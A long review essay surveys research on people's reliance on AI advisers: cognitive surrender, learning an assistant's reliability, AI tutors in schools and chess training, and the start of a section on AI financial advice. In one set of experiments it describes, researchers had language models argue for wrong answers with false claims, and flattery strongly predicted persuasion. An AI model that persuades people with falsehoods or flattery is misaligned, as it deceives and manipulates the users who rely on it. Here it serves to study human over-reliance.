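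Neither team used the strongest models available. This matters little for Shaw and Nave's results, because they decided what GPT-4o would answer, and a newer model with the same instructions could have produced the same mistakes. It matters much more for the film questions. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right about the rest. Participants who took an answer from one of these models instead of saying "I don't know" would often have been right, so the fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't show how current assistants affect people's accuracy on film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to isolate the effect of having an answer available, and they note that nobody has yet tested whether people abstain as rarely when the AI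 is usually right. If people do, they would often benefit.

Shaw is similarly careful about his own results. He calls the experiments a clean demonstration of the phenomenon and not a complete map of how people use AI (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). He does defend the design as realistic in letting participants decide whether to open the chat and what to ask, whereas many studies show people an answer and say that it came from an AI. In the film experiments, however, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" both when they had to request the advice and when it appeared by itself.

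*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets field data on mathematics study as cognitive surrender on a large scale, though such data can't show how much a student thought about an answer before accepting it.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. Neither team included a condition in which a teacher, a website or another participant gave the same wrong answers just as confidently, and people might have followed those as readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause the behaviour. In the conference call, the host asked whether people surrender to human experts in the same way. Shaw replied that an expert knows one field, while an AI will answer on any subject, at any time and with almost no effort from the user. That is a good reason to expect people to defer to AI more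 often than to experts, but it doesn't show that they examine each answer less carefully.

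## Whether people learn when to trust an assistant

People who cannot judge a single answer might still learn, over many answers, how often an assistant is right. Shaw and Nave's experiment with pay and feedback suggests that they can, but each person could use the assistant for only six puzzles. Several 2026 studies followed people through a series of answers from one adviser to see whether its past accuracy changed how much they relied on it.

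### Five conversations with the same adviser

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Students got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence, then discussed five with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those again. In most cases the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary.

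The researchers varied the adviser's track record by group. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
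|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the person was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the person was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the person was sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | One the person was sure of, and right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | One the person was sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | One the person was sure of | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

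In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation, and the adviser's record clearly affected them. But when the adviser had been wrong on all four previous questions, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth. They were so unsure of that question that the researchers would have expected about 40% to switch by chance. Still, there were only two possible answers, so the adviser's record was a good reason to choose the one it didn't give. The students had noticed that record, since they rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

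Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the right answers. The adviser's record made no difference, and about nine in ten people switched, whether the adviser had been right every time or never.

Because the two experiments took place at different times, the students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. As a harder test, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. With feedback, 67% switched when the adviser had always been right and 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

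Feedback therefore protected people from the bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to the good one's first mistake. When an adviser that had been right four times made that mistake, 67% of the people who knew its record gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who did not. Four confirmed right answers are a fair reason to listen to an adviser, but learning to trust a good assistant can make people more likely to accept its rare errors.

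### Why reliance started high

In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. The figure was 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after a mixed record. The researchers conclude that trust in language models is lost rather than gained, but people who got no feedback had nothing to prompt that loss.

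Participants had probably used chatbots before and found them helpful, so their high initial trust may have been reasonable. The experimenters warned them that the model might not always be correct, but also introduced it as an "advisor", which may have encouraged participants to defer to it.

Confirmed success does seem to increase reliance, although there is not much room for it to rise. In Experiment 3, people who knew that the adviser had been right were much easier to persuade than people who did not. In Experiment 4, the starting figure of 83% was inflated because the adviser was mostly defending true answers in those first conversations. Against a fairer baseline of 74%, the rise to 90% was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a third comparison.

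People without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, it persuaded participants in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet in the fifth conversation, they deferred to it as much as people who had heard only true claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

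Only high confidence helped people reject false claims. Across the experiments, someone who was 90% confident in their first answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one, compared with about one point for someone who was 50% confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject knew more about it but were no harder to persuade. A score one standard deviation higher on need for cognition lowered the chance of being persuaded by about four points.

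### What a conversation adds

Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no argument. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Among those who saw only hints, 25% followed the hint when feedback had shown that the source was always right, and 6% did when feedback had shown that it was always wrong. So people can learn from an adviser's record without a conversation, but a conversation makes the adviser much more persuasive whatever its record.

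In Experiment 4, which recruited 386 US adults online, some participants acted as advisers to others. After talking to an AI, people agreed with it 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% for the AI and 50% for humans. A good record also raised the AI's success rate far more than that of the human advisers, which was 51% after four right answers and 45% after a mixed record.

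The human advisers were ordinary participants defending answers the researchers had assigned, often on subjects they knew little about, so this does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a teacher or a financial adviser. Even when the assigned answer was right, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% recognised it as an AI, so mistaking it for a person does not explain why people deferred to it.

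Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high (for example, an 85% chance instead of 70%). But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed receptive.

Participants earned nothing for right answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. The adviser's errors were deliberate, and it defended them as persuasively as it could. An ordinary assistant that makes an unintended mistake may hedge or back down when a user objects, which would give the user more evidence for judging the answer.

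### Too little use of good advice

Other research finds the opposite error even when people get plenty of feedback. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 89 people to watch a cloud of dots for half a second and mark the direction in which some of them moved together. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer and saw the correct one. They did this 54 times with each of seven advisers and earned more for accurate answers. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. Others were equally accurate but more or less confident, or had confidence ratings that were better or worse at predicting when they were right. The last matched the participant in all these respects.

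In the first of two experiments, with 46 people, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. People gave more weight to more accurate advisers, so they learned from the feedback, but too little. Their average weight of advice was 0.36, when it should have been about 0.5 because the seven advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Bailey and colleagues found a similar weight, 0.37, for advisers with a neutral description.

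The loss was greatest with the best adviser. People improved by 16 points with its help but finished 6 points below it, so they would have done better by copying every answer. They finished 12 points below a statistical model that made the best possible use of the same information. According to that model, a 20-point advantage in accuracy should have raised the weight of advice by about 0.17, but the actual increase was only about 0.06.

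Participants' ignorance of the advisers' quality cannot explain this. They recognised that the best adviser was more accurate than they were, though they put the gap at 10 points when it was 20. In the second experiment, the researchers showed 43 people their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block of 54 rounds, and the average weight was still only 0.35. Zonca and colleagues' explanation is that people give their own judgement too much weight and fail to apply what they know about an adviser in general to each particular case. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) likens the second habit to admitting that an adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

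Participants also gave too much weight to advisers who sounded confident but were no more accurate. The university compares their situation to that of someone choosing whether to take investment advice from a show-off or from a cautious acquaintance who is often right.

The form of the advice may explain why Zonca's participants relied on it too little and many of Jones's relied on it too much. Zonca's advisers gave an answer and a confidence rating but no argument, much like the hints that persuaded only 17% of people. Zonca's participants had also seen the dots themselves, whereas a student who is unsure about a physics question has little basis for doubting a fluent explanation. A chatbot's answer is more like Jones's conversations than Zonca's advice, so over-reliance is probably the greater danger when people ask about things they don't know.

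Some people used the advice much better than others. The third of participants who came closest to the statistical model gained 13 points from advice, while the third furthest from it gained almost nothing from most advisers. People whose confidence was a good guide to when they were right did better, even after the researchers accounted for participants' accuracy at the task.

### Quiz teams and their AI teammates

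Gor and colleagues studied people who had both expertise and prompt feedback. The 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16, knowing nothing about them at first. On some questions, an AI could answer for the whole team before anyone had seen its answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams that lost confidence in an AI could mute it for the rest of the game, and one team did this immediately after its AI answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ.

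Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew in advance how every AI would perform. But teams muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted too late 73% of the time, often after the AI had already lost them points, and too early 18% of the time, by almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty. A few early mistakes could lead a team to mute an AI that would have helped it later.

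On other questions, teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then decided together. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% in the later ones. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn which answers to trust, and not just how much to trust an assistant overall. The rounds had different themes, though, so some of the improvement may be due to differences in the questions.

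Strong teams tended to reject good suggestions and weak teams to accept bad ones, while teams of average ability struck the best balance. This is weak evidence because there were only nine teams, but the pattern is plausible, since good players are used to being right and may not notice when they reach the limit of their knowledge.

Agreement from an AI could also mislead. Overall, teams that started with a wrong answer failed to switch to a right one from an AI 3.9% of the time. When one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, they failed to switch 64.5% of the time. This does not prove that the players reasoned badly, because siding with two votes against one is often sensible. But agreement is much weaker evidence if the AI tends to agree with whatever the user says. A person at home who includes their own guess in a question may get an answer that only seems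 to confirm it.

### Judging the answer instead of the adviser

Moral advice is another test, because people can sometimes tell that an adviser is bad without checking its answers. In one of three studies by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first asked an AI about everyday problems. For half of them, the researchers had told the model to give useless advice. It advised one participant, who had asked about teammates not doing their share of the work, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant.

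The AI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma they had already judged, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the $200 he had been promised or to a stranger for $300. Each person read an argument for either the selfish or the generous choice. Among people who had previously received good advice, judgements differed by about 24 points on a 100-point scale depending on which argument they read. Among those who had received nonsense, the gap was about 29 points, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. Those who had received nonsense rated the AI as much less trustworthy, but its advice influenced them at least as much.

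People did react to the advice itself. In another study, with 663 people, a recommendation to sell to the stranger, with no reason given, moved judgements about 7 points towards that choice. When the AI added that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, they moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each answer for obvious faults and defer if it seems good enough, without considering the adviser's record.

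Ignoring an assistant's record, as these participants did, may be reasonable for moral advice, which people can weigh for themselves. Without a correct answer, nobody can say whether they over-relied. It is a poor way to treat factual answers, because a wrong tax rate looks as plausible as a right one and the record would be the only warning. However, participants had seen only three pieces of advice before the dilemma, and a longer run of nonsense might have changed their behaviour as well as their opinion.

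### When people can learn

Prompt feedback has the strongest evidence, because Jones and colleagues assigned it at random and the adviser's record affected only the people who received feedback. Repeated, similar questions probably matter too. The people who learned all answered many questions of one kind, with advice from an adviser whose accuracy was fairly stable, but none of these studies compared similar questions with varied ones. Some knowledge of the subject helps people reject particular wrong answers and weigh advice against their own judgement, but without feedback it did not make them more wary of the adviser.

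When an assistant is usually right, people learn its error rate slowly, even with good feedback. If someone checks 20 answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and its user finds out the truth about one answer in ten, the user will discover a mistake about once every 200 questions.

Some schoolwork meets all of these conditions. A pupil working through algebra exercises with an answer key can check each of the assistant's answers. The exercises resemble one another, and she has been taught the method. But she could infer little from those results about how well the assistant would help with a history essay.

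Everyday questions vary more in how easily users can tell whether an answer was right. If a chatbot's instructions for unfreezing a phone don't work, the user knows within minutes. Users seldom get such a clear test of advice about a rash or a quarrel with a friend. The main risk is that people who have learned to trust an assistant about phones will also trust it about rashes, where they have no evidence of how reliable it is.

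Financial questions divide in a similar way. Users get immediate feedback on a savings rate or an exit fee if they check it on the bank's website. Choosing a pension or an investment meets none of the conditions for most people, because they rarely make such decisions, know little about the subject and get slow feedback that is distorted by luck. Suppose a chatbot's investment tips beat a simple index fund in 60% of years, where chance alone would give 50%. An investor would need about 150 years of results to have a good chance of telling the tips' success from luck.

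Even an investor who notices that the advice is bad might misjudge the reason. In Jones's first experiment, people who had talked to the adviser that was always wrong thought it was about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. An investor who attributes a biased recommendation to an honest mistake may ask the same assistant their next question.

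## Classroom and tutoring experiments

Classroom teaching is supposed to prepare students to solve the next problem alone. An AI tutor can undermine that if a student believes its false answers, or if she relies on its correct answers without learning from them.

Suppose a girl asks a chatbot how to divide one fraction by another, and it wrongly tells her to turn the first fraction upside down, instead of the second, and multiply. She works hard through twenty problems without the chatbot's help, and teaches herself a false rule by practising it. Her brother asks the chatbot for the answers to the same problems and copies them out. The answers are all correct, and he hasn't learned a false rule, but he still can't divide fractions.

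A more accurate chatbot would have kept the girl from believing something false, but it wouldn't have helped her brother learn and might even have made him less inclined to work anything out. Researchers also need different experiments to detect these two harms. They can detect false beliefs by planting errors in the AI's answers, and lost learning by testing students later without the AI.

### Tutors that give wrong answers

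In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning a science or technology subject online with a chatbot that made factual errors. The learners had reading materials, could search the internet and had an incentive to report errors. Their average chance of successfully reporting one was still about 15%, according to Stevens News, the news service of the Stevens Institute of Technology.

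Some learners who did not report an error may still have doubted it, but results on the practice problems suggest that many believed the chatbot. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues call their design quasi-experimental, which usually means that learners were not assigned to groups fully at random. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the learners, though 30 points is a lot to explain that way. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability, and the damage varied with their backgrounds.

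In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. This suggests that preventing false beliefs does not guarantee learning.

AI tutors make mistakes in real classrooms even when researchers don't plant them. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) describes children solving tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while Google's Gemini watched their screens and talked to them. The researchers analysed 1,170 of Gemini's turns in the classroom. In 371 of them (31.7%), Gemini missed an error the child had made. In one example, it wrongly said that the blocks were now nested correctly.

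In 555 turns, the child's work contained an error that was either under discussion or missed by Gemini. Gemini missed the error in two-thirds of those turns, and a child who is told that her program is right has little reason to check it again. In 48 turns, Gemini diagnosed errors that did not exist. A mistake that went unnoticed for several turns may have been counted several times, so these figures don't show what share of separate mistakes Gemini missed.

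### Trust among programming students

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (*Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, 2026) tested whether students who trusted an assistant more were worse at telling its good advice from its bad. They asked 432 undergraduates in computing courses to read 14 short pieces of Python code and work out what each would print. A chatbot recommended an answer to every problem and explained its reasoning. The researchers had written these recommendations in advance, eight right and six wrong. Students could ask follow-up questions, which a live language model answered.

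The students accepted nearly all the recommendations, rejecting only 2.4% of the right ones and following 86.0% of the wrong ones. Pitts and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of all 14 problems on which a student accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, and the average was 61.8%. A student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, so the students' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

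As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, students gave no answer of their own before using the chatbot, so the 86.0% probably includes some mistakes they would have made alone. No group worked without the chatbot, so it is unclear whether it helped students overall.

Students who trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately, with a correlation of −0.42. A student one standard deviation more trusting than average scored about 4.5 points lower, or a little over half a problem out of 14. Students hardly ever rejected right advice, so their scores depended almost entirely on how much wrong advice they rejected, and 43% of the advice was wrong. With a tutor that was nearly always right, the more suspicious students might have done worse, so this result does not show that distrust is good for students in general.

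Pitts and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the direction of cause is also uncertain, as it was for Shaw and Nave. Students who had caught the chatbot in several mistakes may have given it a low rating for that reason.

The researchers then looked at need for cognition and AI literacy, measured by students' own ratings of how well they understood AI systems and their limitations. Neither was related to appropriate reliance by itself, but both made the link between trust and appropriate reliance steeper. The published results imply that, among students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, those high in AI literacy scored about four points better than those low in it. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation above average, that advantage disappeared. The pattern for need for cognition was similar, with an advantage of about three points among low-trust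 students and a slight disadvantage among high-trust students.

One explanation is that understanding AI, or enjoying hard thinking, helps only students who are suspicious enough to examine the answer. Another is that students with these traits lowered their trust more sharply when they found a mistake. The data fit both explanations. The interactions were also small, and both would fall just short of statistical significance after a strict correction for testing four traits.

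Students who rated their programming knowledge higher relied on the chatbot more appropriately in an earlier pilot, but not in the larger study. For the pilot, reported in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave similar problems to 50 students and found a correlation of 0.37. In the larger study the correlation was −0.04. The pilot result may have been a fluke of a small sample. Students' general opinion of their programming may also be a poor predictor of whether they will trace a particular loop to the end.

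### School mathematics with ChatGPT

A trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey made lost learning a prominent worry. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared pupils who practised mathematics with a plain version of ChatGPT, with a tutor version, or with no AI. According to The Hechinger Report, a US education news organisation, teachers first reviewed a topic with the whole class. Pupils then practised using the method randomly assigned to their classroom, and finally took a test without AI. They went through this cycle four times in the autumn of 2023, with a different topic and 90 minutes of practice each time.

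During practice, pupils with plain ChatGPT scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127% higher. On the test, the plain ChatGPT group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had practised without AI. The tutor group did about as well as those pupils, so its advantage in practice did not carry over to the test.

These percentages are relative differences between scores, not percentage points. If pupils without AI averaged 60 marks on the test, a score 17% lower would be about 50.

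Many pupils with plain ChatGPT just asked for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they used it as a crutch. That is probably the main reason for the lower test scores, but pupils may also have believed wrong answers. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time and solved only about half of the practice problems correctly. Its method was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. A pupil who studied its working carefully could have learned a bad method, like the girl with the fractions.

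The tutor version does not show whether the loss came from copying answers or from believing wrong ones, because it differed from plain ChatGPT in two ways. The researchers told it to give hints instead of answers and supplied it with the correct solutions. Either change might have prevented the loss. A newer model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students would be misled much less often, but they would still be tempted to copy.

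The pupils did not recognise how the tools had affected their learning. Those who used plain ChatGPT did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better on the test than they would have without it.

### A chess tutor that is almost never wrong

The two harms are easier to separate in chess than in school mathematics, because a modern chess program plays far better than any club member and hardly ever recommends a bad move. Stefanos Poulidis, of the business school INSEAD, and two of the researchers from the Turkish study, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, ran a 12-week trial of computer chess training. The trial had 216 participants, according to Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. All belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger.

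Everyone played training games against a program matched to their level. At important positions, the program told them that there was a best move but not what it was. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' description of the platform, the "self-regulated" group differed from the "system-regulated" group only in having a button that players could press at any time to see the best move.

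Over the 12 weeks, players with the button improved their performance by 30% and players without it by 64%, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The trial had no randomly chosen group without AI, so it shows how much being able to see the answer on demand reduced improvement, but not how training with AI compares with training without it. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than club members who did not take part, though those members may have been less keen to begin with.

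Players with the button did better during the training games and worse when they played without help. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last. Asking for help reduced their learning when positions were difficult but within their reach. It made little difference with very easy or very hard positions, presumably because players had less to learn from struggling with them. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer games, so less practice may explain part of their lower gain. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks later.

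Someone can judge an assistant's reliability correctly and still rely on it too much when trying to learn. Misplaced trust cannot explain these results, because the program was trustworthy and the players understood the downside of using it. One told the researchers that the option "won't win me games against humans later on". Asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked training with no tips. Stronger players were no less affected than weaker ones, but those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial were affected less.

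### Two experiments in which AI helped

In both of these trials, students did worst when they could get answers freely. Two experiments with university students point the other way.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook before a multiple-choice test. One group had only the text. A second group also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after reading alone for ten minutes. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and looked up relevant passages of the textbook before replying. Students had neither the tutor nor the text during the test, and they earned 25 euro cents for each right answer.

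Students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without it, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that making students read first would help them. Instead, students with unrestricted access gained 0.34 standard deviations, and those who had to read first gained 0.13, too small to distinguish from no gain.

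The advantage of unrestricted access over delayed access, 0.21 standard deviations, is less certain than the overall gain. It is reported as significant in the paper's summary, but its p-value is 0.066, so a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the two kinds of access were equally effective. Students who waited also had the tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25.

The students' behaviour makes the result easier to believe. Those with unrestricted access read for 5.7 minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, then asked gradually more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of longer questions as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues think these students had been accumulating points they did not understand, and that an immediate explanation would have helped them follow the rest of the text.

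The second experiment tested whether such gains last. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use any AI they liked, with ChatGPT already open on the screen. The others could use the web and the library but no AI. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

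Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, which had five questions and on which the others averaged 56.3%. They scored 5.1 points higher on a ten-question test a week later. These differences amount to about a third of a question and half a question. Both equal 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out. About a third of the students with access never used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

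Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. Students allowed to use AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate this could explain about a third of the difference. Cheating is less likely to explain the gain a week later, when nobody had ChatGPT open.

The essays give some evidence about the two harms. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort students who used ChatGPT by their conversations with it. About half had worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. The first essays of students who had it do the work were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, when they had to write alone, the advantage fell to 0.02. Students who had asked for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay and 0.22 standard deviations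 on the second, though that estimate is imprecise.

The contrast was weaker on the knowledge tests. A week later, students who had asked the AI for explanations scored 0.29 standard deviations above the group without AI, and those who had used it to do the work scored 0.19 above. The samples are too small to show that the two groups of AI users differed. The students also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

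### Why the results disagree

The trials differ in so many ways that no single comparison can isolate the cause. The most important difference is probably whether the AI could do the student's practice for them.

| Trial | Learners | Could the AI do the practice for them? | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain ChatGPT | High-school pupils | Yes, though often wrongly | 17% lower than pupils who never had AI |
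| Bastani and colleagues, tutor version | High-school pupils | No, it gave hints | About the same as pupils who never had AI |
| Chess, with the button | Club members, half aged 18 or under | Yes | Improved by 30%, against 64% with no button |
| Fischer and colleagues | University students | There was only a text to read | 0.23 standard deviations higher than with the text alone |
| Contractor and Reyes | University students | It could write the essay but not take the test | 0.27 standard deviations higher, at once and a week later |

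Berlin students who asked the tutor about the textbook had no exercises for it to complete and did not know the test questions, so they could only ask it to help them understand. A pupil with twenty equations to solve, or a player with a move to make, could ask for the solution or the move. Contractor and Reyes see a similar pattern across 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner. They put the loss in the Turkish trial at 0.19 standard deviations.

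This also resolves most of the apparent conflict over restricting help. In the chess trial, withholding the solution helped players. Fischer and colleagues instead restricted when students could use the tutor, and making them wait did not help. A teacher could act on both results by letting students ask the tutor for help at any time but preventing it from giving answers.

#### The design of the tool

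Tutors built to withhold answers seem to prevent losses, but their gains vary. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. All of them used the same mathematics program, with videos, exercises and worked solutions, and some also had an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Pupils with the tutor attempted fewer questions but recovered better from mistakes. Among pupils who needed three right answers in a row to move on, the tutor raised scores a week later by about three percentage points on material from the first exercise they had practised, but this gain was only marginally significant.

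Other purpose-built tutors have done better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which college students learned more from an AI tutor than from a class built around active participation. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial in which human tutors supervised the replies of LearnLM, a model designed for teaching. Pupils who used LearnLM succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% for pupils taught by human tutors alone and 56% for those who got fixed hints. The supervisors could catch errors before pupils saw them, so this result may not apply to a chatbot that a pupil uses alone.

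#### Incentives

The Berlin students knew they would soon take a test without the tutor and earn money for every right answer, so copying would have gained them nothing. The rule of three right answers in a row had a similar effect in Tennessee, because a pupil who got one answer from the tutor still had to solve the next question. With ordinary homework, students often get credit for finished work no matter who did it.

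Students may also stop trying when they lose access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people and found that those who had received brief AI help did worse and gave up sooner once they had to work alone. Glessmer objects to reading much into such results when participants earn the same small fee whatever they do, since they have little reason to struggle with fractions without help.

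However, incentives can't be the whole explanation. The chess players wanted to improve, could earn bonuses of up to $150 and knew that using the button was hindering their progress, yet they pressed it more every week.

#### Age

The effect of age is harder to judge from these trials, because the school pupils mostly did exercises and the university students mostly read and wrote. The best comparison comes from non-experimental research by Strömberg and colleagues on pupils in grades 7 to 12 in central China, described in The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their scores in exams without AI had fallen by 20%, compared with pupils who had not yet started. Exam scores fell by 24% among lower secondary pupils and by 17% among older ones.

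Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, and their start dates are self-reported. The estimates are therefore right only if users and non-users would have progressed alike without AI, which may not be true if pupils turned to AI when they began to struggle. Being older does not fully protect learners either. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software engineers who learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it.

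Studies differ on whether weaker students gain or lose more than stronger ones. In Berlin, the gains were concentrated among students who had done poorly on an earlier test, whereas at Middlebury, students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. In China, the top third of pupils lost more than the bottom third.

#### Explanations or answers

Most of these findings are consistent with the idea that students learn more when they ask AI for explanations than when they ask for answers. More than half of the Middlebury students whose comments the researchers could classify said that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it. But the evidence that asking for explanations causes the extra learning is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests, because students choose what to ask for, and the careful ones would probably learn more anyway. The chess trial offers the strongest evidence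 because it randomized who could see the answers.

The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effect of AI did not differ significantly by subject, type of task, length of study or version of the model. Its categories were broad, and it may have missed real differences. Still, the result is a reason for caution about explanations based on five trials, which may not hold across dozens.

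#### Time

Most of the experiments were also much shorter than a school year, and a gain measured after a week may not last a term. Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in which students who had relied on AI to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later. In the Chinese data, the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear.

The laboratory experiments also kept students working. At Middlebury, students with AI spent as long on the task as those without it, and used the time they saved on writing to read and search. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result holds only when both groups spend equal time, since many students use AI in ordinary coursework to finish sooner. The Chinese pupils cut their average time on an assignment from 64 minutes to 45, but those who used AI and still spent about as long on homework as classmates without it did just as well in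 exams.

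## Studies of AI financial advice

Questions about money often have no single right answer, so researchers have to choose a standard for judging AI financial advice. One team compared the advice with economic theory, another with an expert's view of which shares suited an investor, and a third with the outcomes of real loans.

### Following a chatbot's advice for life

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's financial advice every year of their adult lives. Their standard was life-cycle theory, a branch of economics about how people should spend, save and invest from their first job until death, given unpredictable income and investment returns.

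The researchers began by asking 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide their savings between shares and safer options. The researchers kept 952 of the responses. People's own wording matters because a chatbot can respond only to what they tell it. These respondents described their finances in just 43 words on average, and about a third gave no numbers.

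The simulation followed 1,000 imaginary people who started work at 22 with no savings, retired at 65 and died by 90. For each year of each life, it went through the same steps:

1. The program picked the messages of a survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any figures with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 read the messages and wrote its advice, with no memory of earlier years.
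3. A smaller model turned the advice into dollar amounts for spending and for each type of investment.
4. The program applied that year's pay rise, job loss or market return, and moved on to the next year.

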